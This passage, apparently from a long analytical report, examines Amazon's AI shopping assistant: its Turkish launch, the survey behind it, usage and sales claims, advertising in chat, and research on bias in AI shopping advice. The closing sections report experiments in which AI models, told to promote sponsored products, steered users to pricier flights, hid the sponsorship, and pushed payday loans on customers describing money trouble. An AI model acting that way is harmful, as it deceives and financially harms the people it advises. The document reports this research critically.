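The Turkish description may be simpler because Alexa has had little presence in Turkish. Amazon's undated App Store page for the Alexa app lists nine languages, including German, French and Arabic but not Turkish. If the list is still current, few customers in Turkey will have past conversations with Alexa that a shopping assistant could draw on. It is unclear whether Amazon now sells Alexa+ or Echo devices there.

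Language can't be the whole explanation, though, because Arabic is on the list and the Emirates still received only a beta. Amazon may prefer to start its smaller markets with research and comparison, where a mistake produces a bad answer rather than an unwanted order.

The Alexa name may also help Amazon less in Turkey than in the United States, where people already knew it from Echo devices.

Burak Erdem, Amazon's country manager for Turkey, promised to keep expanding Alexa for Shopping with new features (Gün, *Burak Erdem*, 2026). This is a weaker commitment than Amazon made in the Emirates, where it named specific improvements and promised them "in the months ahead".

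### The survey behind the launch

At an event on 6 November at the Rahmi M. Koç Museum in Istanbul, Erdem gave the clearest public reason for bringing the assistant to Turkey. He and Bekir Ağırdır, founder of the research company Veri Enstitüsü ("Data Institute"), presented a survey of what people in Turkey expect from online shopping. Erdem told Anadolu Ajansı that the survey's third striking result, after trust and speed, was about AI. "Turkish customers are actually very open to AI," he said, adding that Amazon was trying to meet this expectation with Alexa for Shopping. Six days later, Amazon used the survey again to promote the beta. A24's *Amazon'un yapay zekâ destekli alışveriş asistanı Alexa, beta sürümüyle Türkiye'de* quotes Erdem as saying that the survey showed a "high inclination" towards shopping with AI.

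The survey covered 2,530 people, of whom 69% had shopped online in the previous six months. Half of these online shoppers, or roughly 870 people, were open to AI-assisted shopping. That is 35% of the whole sample and a large potential audience for a new tool, but "very open" overstates an even split. Saying you are open to something in a survey also requires no commitment.

The survey also asked which uses of AI people valued most. Medyaloji's *E-Ticaret Standartları Endeksi açıklandı* gives the four leading answers, which fit the beta rather poorly:

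| Use of AI | Share who valued it | Among the functions Anadolu Ajansı lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking prices | 33% | No |
| Warnings about product authenticity and trustworthy sellers | 31% | No |
| Finding a product faster | 27% | Partly, through research and recommendations |
| Summaries of customer reviews | 27% | No, but Amazon's beta in the Emirates includes them |

The shares add up to 118%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer, yet only a third chose the most popular use. The order at the top is uncertain because the gap between price tracking and authenticity warnings is no larger than the likely sampling error, which would be about two percentage points in either direction if all the online shoppers answered and the sample was random.

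Medyaloji's article says that consumers mainly want AI to make buying easier and safer, not to give them more product recommendations, which are one of the beta's three main functions. The article doesn't give the share of people who valued recommendations, so they may have ranked fifth by only a small margin. But the survey is at least as good an argument for an assistant that watches prices and checks sellers as for the one Amazon launched.

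### Price tracking and real discounts

Price tracking should be the easiest missing feature for Amazon to add, because it already has the software. It would also suit how Erdem presents Amazon in Turkey. He told Anadolu Ajansı that customers want "real discounts" rather than prices that go up and down or large percentages. Amazon's November sale, Gülümseten Kasım (roughly "the November that makes you smile"), has a slogan that contrasts real discounts with inflated ones.

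According to Medyaloji, the sale offers deals on hundreds of thousands of products and the year's lowest prices on tens of thousands. Most of the deals therefore aren't the year's lowest prices, and customers can't easily identify the ones that are without a price chart. Even a 30-day chart would help, since it would cover the period that Turkey's discount rule uses.

High inflation makes a longer price chart harder to interpret in Turkey than in Canada. If most prices rise during the year, many products will have been cheaper in January than they can reasonably be in November. A customer who waits for January's price may never get it, while the product becomes more expensive. For the same reason, a year-low price in lira is more impressive than it would be in a country with stable prices.

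Erdem said that if the price of a deal product falls further during a sale, Amazon will credit buyers the difference as a gift card when the sale ends. Customers therefore have one less reason to watch the price after buying, though they can spend the refund only at Amazon. The policy doesn't help them find out whether the product was cheaper before the sale.

Erdem also recommended visiting the store often, because its flash deals change daily and end quickly. With a price alert, customers wouldn't have to keep checking for them. But they might also visit less, and shops have reason to want people to keep browsing.

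### Warnings about sellers

Turkish shoppers' concern with authenticity goes beyond their hopes for AI. Asked what strengthens their trust in an online shop, 48% named the safety of their payment and personal information, 40% confidence that products are genuine, and 38% help from the platform when something goes wrong. Doubts about authenticity were also among the experiences that most damaged trust.

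An assistant that only summarises listings and reviews would be unreliable at identifying counterfeits. A counterfeiter can copy the real product's description, and early reviews may come from buyers who haven't noticed the difference. To give useful warnings, the assistant would need records of complaints, returns and the seller's suppliers. Amazon has much of this information, but a language model can't infer it from the product page.

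Such warnings would also be awkward for Amazon. If it has good evidence that a seller's perfume is fake, it should remove the listing instead of letting the assistant advise against it. Warnings make more sense in doubtful cases, such as a new seller offering an expensive brand at half the usual price, but an honest seller would also have the most reason to object in those cases.

### How independent the survey was

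The survey's publicity describes it as research that Veri Enstitüsü carried out "independently" for Amazon Turkey. Haber7's *Türkiye’nin ilk E-Ticaret Standartları Endeksi açıklandı* (2026) and a Medyaloji article contain an identical sentence about the company's independence, which both outlets almost certainly copied from a press release. Temür (2026) credited Amazon with the research in the headline, *Amazon araştırdı! Tüketicinin e-Ticaret’te önceliği güven ve hızlı teslimat*. Fayn's *Amazon Türkiye araştırması* (2026) is tagged "ücretli-ortaklık" (paid partnership). The number of articles about the survey is therefore not evidence that several journalists checked it.

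Even when a research company independently chooses the sample and counts the answers, its client can still influence which questions it asks and which results receive attention. The publicity emphasised that 40% of online shoppers named Amazon as the brand that sets the standard for online shopping. Anadolu Ajansı gives no figures for other brands. The 40% is impressive if people could name only one brand, but a competitor might have scored higher if they could name several.

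Erdem told Anadolu Ajansı that, in a Veri Enstitüsü survey the previous year, Amazon was the online retailer whose discounts customers trusted most, with 83%. Medyaloji reports that this was 83% of the Amazon customers surveyed. Amazon customers are more likely to trust its discounts than people who avoid it, so the figure doesn't show how shoppers in general compare Amazon with its competitors.

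The survey's results on AI are more believable than those on Amazon's reputation. Amazon had a motive to find that people were open to AI, but much less reason to invent a preference for price tracking and seller warnings over the functions it was about to advertise. Online shops in general received their lowest published ratings for consumer protection (57%) and for price and transparency (56%), compared with 72% for apps and websites. The low ratings are uncomfortable for any large retailer, although Medyaloji also reports that Amazon's customers rated their own experience above the average in every main area.

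### The Turkish market and its assistants

Turkey's Trade Ministry put online sales in 2025 at more than 4.57 trillion lira, up 52.2% from 2024. That is about $91 billion at the exchange rate on the day of Amazon's announcement, and more at 2025 rates, because the lira was stronger then. Inflation accounts for much of the growth, so the quantity of goods people bought online rose far less than 52%.

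Amazon entered the Turkish market late, opening amazon.com.tr in September 2018 with 15 categories and products from more than 1,000 local businesses (Daily Sabah, 2018). Hundreds of thousands of people in Turkey had already ordered from its American site. Erdem says that Prime now delivers to 30% of the population on the same day and to about 80% by the next day. This fits what shoppers want, since 81% of those surveyed expected fast delivery to take no more than two days. Delivery speed matters for the assistant too, because finding the right product is of limited use if another shop can deliver it sooner.

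The leading local platforms are Trendyol and Hepsiburada. TGRT Haber's *Yapay zeka alışveriş tercihlerimizi değiştiriyor* (2026) reports that both do well in Narron's index of how visible Turkish online shops are in AI shopping advice, and that specialist brands also feature prominently. The index measures whether general AI services recommend a shop, not how good the shop's own assistant is.

Alexa ile Alışveriş can help only people who have already opened Amazon's app or website. Someone who asks a general chatbot where to buy a vacuum cleaner may go straight to Trendyol and never see Amazon's assistant. The survey also found that 69% of online shoppers would stay with a platform they knew and trusted even if an unfamiliar one sold the same product for 10% less. This preference helps Amazon keep its customers when smaller rivals undercut it, but also makes it harder for Amazon to win customers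 from Trendyol and Hepsiburada.

Other Turkish companies have introduced shopping assistants. The supermarket chain CarrefourSA launched one called Alista in June 2026 (Donanım Günlüğü, *Alista ile Akıllı Alışveriş Deneyimi Başladı Yapay Zeka 1*, 2026). Supermarket shoppers buy many of the same cheap products every week, so they need less advice than people choosing earbuds and benefit more from a tool that fills the basket quickly.

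Six days after Amazon's announcement, inveon.ai, a spin-off of the Turkish e-commerce company Inveon, introduced a tool called ASA Voice Shopping. Customers can search for products, check stock and add items to the cart by voice, according to Webrazzi's *Inveon'un spin-off'u inveon.ai, sesli alışveriş deneyimi ASA Voice Shopping'i kullanıma sundu* (2026). Shopping by voice in this way is much of what Alexa offers Echo owners in the United States. If enough Turkish retailers adopt the tool, their customers may get used to voice shopping with another company's assistant before Amazon offers it in Turkish.

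## How good and how impartial the shopping advice is

Amazon's figures show that its shopping assistant has many users, who buy more than other customers. These figures don't measure the quality of the advice, since customers can also buy products that don't suit them. Few outside researchers have tested the assistant itself. A team at Cornell University audited Rufus, but most other experiments used general AI models in simulated shops.

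### What Amazon's figures count

| When Amazon gave the figure | Customers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 250 million | Rufus users in 2025 up to that point |
| May 2026 | More than 300 million | Rufus users in all of 2025 |
| October and November 2026 | More than 400 million | Users over the previous 12 months |

The 300 million and 400 million figures overlap, because the 12 months to November 2026 include the 2025 Christmas season. Constantin had already reported the 400 million as users of Alexa for Shopping at the end of October, so Toneguzzi's broader description in November probably covers the same people.

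It is less clear what someone has to do to count as a user. Amazon described the 300 million as customers whom Rufus had helped to research, compare and buy products, which sounds like more than opening the chat once. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes the same 300 million as customers who used it. The 400 million may also include people who only saw one of the AI answers that now appear by default in the US search bar.

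Amazon's sales claims are harder to interpret. The company credits Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annual sales, updating Jassy's October 2025 estimate of more than $10 billion. Smith (2025) reports in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* that the $10 billion comes from an internal measure called "downstream impact", which credits Rufus with purchases up to seven days after a conversation.

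A seven-day window makes sense for a tent, which people may consider for a few days. But if a customer had already chosen the tent before asking whether it was waterproof, Amazon would have made the sale anyway. Amazon has to estimate how many such sales to leave out, and it doesn't appear to have published its method. PPC Land also cautions that the calculation depends on assumptions.

Even at face value, the effect is modest for a company of Amazon's size. Twelve billion dollars a year is $3 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon (2026) reported about $156 billion in sales outside its cloud business, so the assistant would account for roughly 2%. (The comparison is rough, because Amazon's revenue includes only its fees on other merchants' sales, while the $12 billion may include the full price.)

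### Why users might buy more anyway

Amazon reports a 60% higher purchase rate for Rufus users, but this may be partly because shoppers who use Rufus differ from those who don't. Such differences can produce a large gap even if the assistant has no effect on purchases.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop. 200 have come to buy, and half of them do. The other 800 are browsing, and 5% of them buy something. The people who came to buy have more questions, so 100 of them use the assistant, while 80 of the browsers do. Suppose also that the assistant has no effect on anyone's decision.

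| | Came to buy | Browsing | Purchases | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 100 | 80 | 50 + 4 = 54 | 30% |
| Didn't use it | 100 | 720 | 50 + 36 = 86 | 10.5% |

Shoppers who use the assistant are almost three times as likely to buy as those who don't, but the shop would have made the same 140 sales without it. The whole difference comes from who chose to use the assistant. More than half of its users had come to buy, compared with about one in eight of the other shoppers.

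Amazon's 60% gap is much smaller, and it could arise even if fewer of the people who came to buy had used the assistant. If only 44 of those 200 people and the same 80 browsers had used it, users would still have been 61% more likely to buy.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection happens on Amazon. PPC Land cites research by the marketing agency Tinuiti, which found that ten-word searches triggered an AI response about 68% of the time, compared with 15% for single-word searches. Someone who types ten words about a pushchair probably has a clearer idea of what they want than someone who types "pushchair". If so, Amazon's software steers likely buyers to the assistant before the assistant has given any advice.

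The assistant may still have an effect. Amazon could reduce the uncertainty by comparing customers with similar shopping histories, but a shopping history doesn't show new needs, such as replacing a kettle that broke that morning.

### What a randomised test would add

The better method is to choose at random who gets the assistant. In the invented shop, each group of 500 visitors would contain about 100 people who had come to buy and 400 browsers. Each group would make about 70 purchases, a rate of 14%, and the shop would correctly conclude that the assistant had no effect. The shop would have to compare everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't, because looking only at those who used it would bring back the original problem.

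Amazon probably runs such tests internally, since it can easily hide a button from some customers, but it doesn't appear to have published one for Rufus or Alexa for Shopping.

Another company has allowed researchers to publish its results. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at a large international shopping platform. One involved 44,614 customers who had asked for help before buying. The platform gave two-thirds of them an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot.

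Everyone in this experiment had asked for help, and those who got it were chosen at random, so different intentions can't explain the result. But the experiment compared the service with no service. Amazon customers who ignore the assistant still have the search bar, the reviews and other shoppers' answers, so the assistant probably adds less. When the platform used AI to improve its existing search and product descriptions, sales rose by only 2–3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect.

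The experiments also raise doubts that Amazon's assistant causes the 50% higher spending per order that Jassy reported among its US users. On the other platform, AI led more people to buy something but hardly changed how much each buyer spent. If Amazon's assistant works similarly, most of the 50% reflects who uses it, since people choosing an expensive product have more reason to ask for advice.

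Fang and colleagues found that returns didn't rise and customer ratings didn't fall, which is some evidence that the AI wasn't leading people to buy things they regretted. However, they couldn't separate the effects of better information and more persuasive writing, and the platform didn't let them read the chatbot's conversations. Two of the five authors were consultants to the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

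### How advertising enters the conversation

Sellers have long paid Amazon to show their products more prominently in search results. In June 2026, Amazon Ads told them that ads from their existing campaigns could also appear automatically in Alexa for Shopping. It gave the example of a customer asking for the best lamp for a child's room, and described this as an especially good moment to advertise. That customer may therefore see both lamps that the software chose because they suit the room and lamps whose sellers paid for them to appear.

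Amazon also sells sponsored prompts, which appear in search results and on product pages. Tapping one opens a conversation with the assistant about the advertised product or brand. Amazon describes the prompts to advertisers as a "virtual product expert" and says that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with one continue talking about that brand. Customers may believe the advice is neutral, even though an advertiser has paid for the subject of the conversation.

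Amazon also places ads in replies to spoken requests on Alexa devices. In Amazon's example, a customer asks to see mirrorless cameras, and one of the results is a sponsored product.

Advertisers didn't pay for ads in Rufus during the test period. The Keyword reported that Amazon planned to start charging them for each click, according to a sales presentation that the trade magazine Adweek had obtained. Amazon confirmed that the presentation was genuine. Business Insider had reported in April 2025 that Amazon's internal plans projected Rufus would add more than $700 million to operating profit that year and $1.2 billion by 2027. Smith notes that these projections included revenue from ads in Rufus's answers.

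It isn't clear how easily customers can tell the ads from the advice. Amazon Ads doesn't describe the label shoppers see in a conversation, and Amazon doesn't mention advertising on its help page about the assistant. It is also unclear whether the same ads appear in Canada and Turkey.

A "Sponsored" label on a product's picture would help customers see that the seller paid for it to appear, but not whether the payment affected what the assistant wrote. For example, the assistant might write two enthusiastic sentences about a sponsored lamp and one flat sentence about a cheaper one. Whether the payment affected the wording depends on whether the model's input identifies the sponsored lamp, and on what Amazon has instructed the model to do with that information.

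### The shop as adviser

Any shop that advises its customers has a reason to recommend whatever earns it the most, and advertising makes Amazon's reason unusually strong. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) put the company's advertising sales at $19.64 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly twice the combined operating profit of its North American and international segments, which include its shops. As with outside agents, an assistant that took customers straight to the best product would show them fewer ads.

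Amazon also has reasons to give good advice. Returns cost it money, and a customer whose tent leaks may buy the next one elsewhere. These incentives mainly discourage serious mistakes. They do little to stop the assistant from recommending a lamp that costs $5 more than an equally good one, because the customer will be satisfied and never find out about the cheaper lamp.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, distinguishes AI agents that shop for a customer from those that help a business answer customers' questions. It gives Amazon's assistant, Rufus, as an example of the second kind.

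Amazon replies that advertising helps shoppers discover new products and brands that "best serve their needs", and that its data on shopping and browsing makes the ads relevant. This is partly convincing, because a new company with an excellent lamp and no reviews may have no other way to get noticed. But relevance is a lower standard than good advice, since an ad for a suitable lamp is relevant even if a better one costs half as much. Amazon also tells advertisers that adding prompts to one type of ad increases conversions by 6%, which benefits the brand but may or may not benefit the customer.

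Amazon's own brands are another possible source of bias. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021) compared sponsored and unpaid recommendations of related products on Amazon's pages, and found that the sponsored ones favoured Amazon's brands significantly more. In *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), Amazon's batteries received an average of 520 sponsored recommendations and 46 unpaid ones, while other companies' products didn't show this difference. Only 17 of the 5,352 products in that audit were Amazon's own, so the average depends on very few items.

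Both audits predate Rufus's release to all US customers, and neither tested an AI assistant. They are still relevant because the assistant can now draw on sponsored campaigns too.

### An audit of Rufus in different kinds of English

The Cornell team tested whether Rufus works equally well for people who write English differently (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*). They started with questions that Amazon had suggested or said customers were asking, and used software to rewrite them from standard American English into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capital letters or punctuation, and versions with typing errors. They then entered all 720 questions into the Amazon app by hand, clearing the chat history after each one.

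Rufus gave incorrect answers significantly more often to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard English. Typos made the problem worse.

When the researchers asked Rufus about a particular product with a question such as "Is this jacket machine washable?", it got 6 of 108 answers wrong (6%). When they left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, it failed on 25 of 36 questions (69%), searching for other products instead of answering.

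The washing instructions were on the jacket's page either way, so Rufus probably misinterpreted the question before it looked anything up. Without "is", the sentence looks more like a keyword search for washable jackets. This should be fairly easy to fix, and the researchers suggest training Rufus on common grammatical patterns like this. Until then, a customer who gets a page of other jackets may get an answer by asking again in a full sentence.

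The audit measured whether Rufus understood simple questions, not whether it recommended good products. For questions about a specific item, the researchers accepted an answer if Rufus pointed to relevant text on the product page, though the seller's text could be false. Software produced the dialect versions of the questions, and real speakers may phrase theirs differently. Amazon has since changed the underlying models, so the failure rate could now be much lower. The audit covered only English, so it doesn't show how well the assistant handles informal Turkish or Canadian French.

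### What other AI models buy

The remaining experiments didn't involve Amazon's assistant. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models in a simulated online store called ACES. Each model saw a page of eight similar products, with listings taken from Amazon, and chose one for a typical customer. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels over hundreds of pages in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. This let them estimate the effect of each change separately.

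The table shows what would happen to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise its rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The "Sponsored" label made the models slightly less likely to choose a product, but sellers also pay for a better position, which often mattered more. By the study's estimates, moving the product from the bottom row to the top and labelling it "Sponsored" would raise its chances of being chosen from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its chances would hardly change. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much.

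"Overall Pick" is the shop's own endorsement. Its effect is large, so even a shop that sells no ads could use its own labels to influence what AI models buy.

The models also made basic mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. The models made fewer errors when the differences were larger, so a customer is more likely to lose a little money this way than a lot.

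Sellers could take advantage of the models too. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but a few worked very well, and one raised a phone cover's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

These findings are relevant to Amazon's assistant because Amazon also uses a Claude Sonnet model, but they may not carry over directly. Amazon adds its own instructions and data, and a new version of a model can behave differently. For example, when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

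Bansal and colleagues tested a more distant possibility, in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. They simulated a market of fictional restaurants and contractors, where agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

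Amazon's assistant looks up listings instead of waiting for sellers to make offers, so a quick reply wouldn't help a seller. But in both simulations, the order in which options appeared affected the choice, which is a good reason to ask for alternatives before accepting the assistant's first suggestion.

### Sponsored recommendations in chat

The models in ACES had no instructions to favour sponsored products. Two studies from 2026 examined what happens when a company gives a model such instructions.

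In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers had chosen a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone picking at random would select a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had promoted any books, and which ones.

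| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with the model told to hide the promotion and no labels | 40.7% | 9.5% |

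Putting the sponsored books first in the chat made little difference. Telling the model to promote them nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, compared with search. The labels and the warning lowered that share by less than six percentage points, which could have been chance.

For Amazon's assistant, this means the instructions to the model matter more than the presence of ads. A sponsored lamp that appears first with a neutral description may not influence many people. If Amazon told the model to recommend the lamp, labelling it as an ad might not be enough to protect customers. No public evidence shows that Amazon does this, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

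The book experiment may overstate how easily people change their minds about more important purchases. Participants could give up their book for $1, and roughly two-thirds did. Most evidently didn't care much which book they chose, and they would probably be harder to persuade when buying a washing machine. Those who talked to a persuasive model kept their books about as often as the others, so the model hadn't left them noticeably less satisfied. Once they learned about the promotion, the share keeping their books fell by around five percentage points.

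In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models by repeating earlier experiments by Wu and colleagues. Each model acted as an assistant on a travel website that had deals with certain airlines. A customer wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or a comparable unsponsored flight for $500–700. The ten openly available models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, with a range of 17% to 81%. The two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

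In another test, the customer had already decided to book the cheaper flight. The ten models still brought up a sponsored alternative in 42% of cases, usually without making the sponsorship clear.

The worst results involved loans. The researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then had a customer describe serious money problems. The two OpenAI models promoted such a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. These models didn't reliably put the customer's interests ahead of the company's instructions. Newer or more capable models may refuse more often, and a shopping assistant has little reason to offer loans.

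Maier and colleagues also found that when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify.

Customers can easily try this with Alexa for Shopping, since comparing products is one of its main functions in both Canada and Turkey. It may work less well than in the experiment, where the models were given both flights, because Amazon's software may leave the cheaper lamp out of the comparison. Customers in Canada can reduce this risk by choosing which products to compare, although paid placement affects the order of the search results they choose from.
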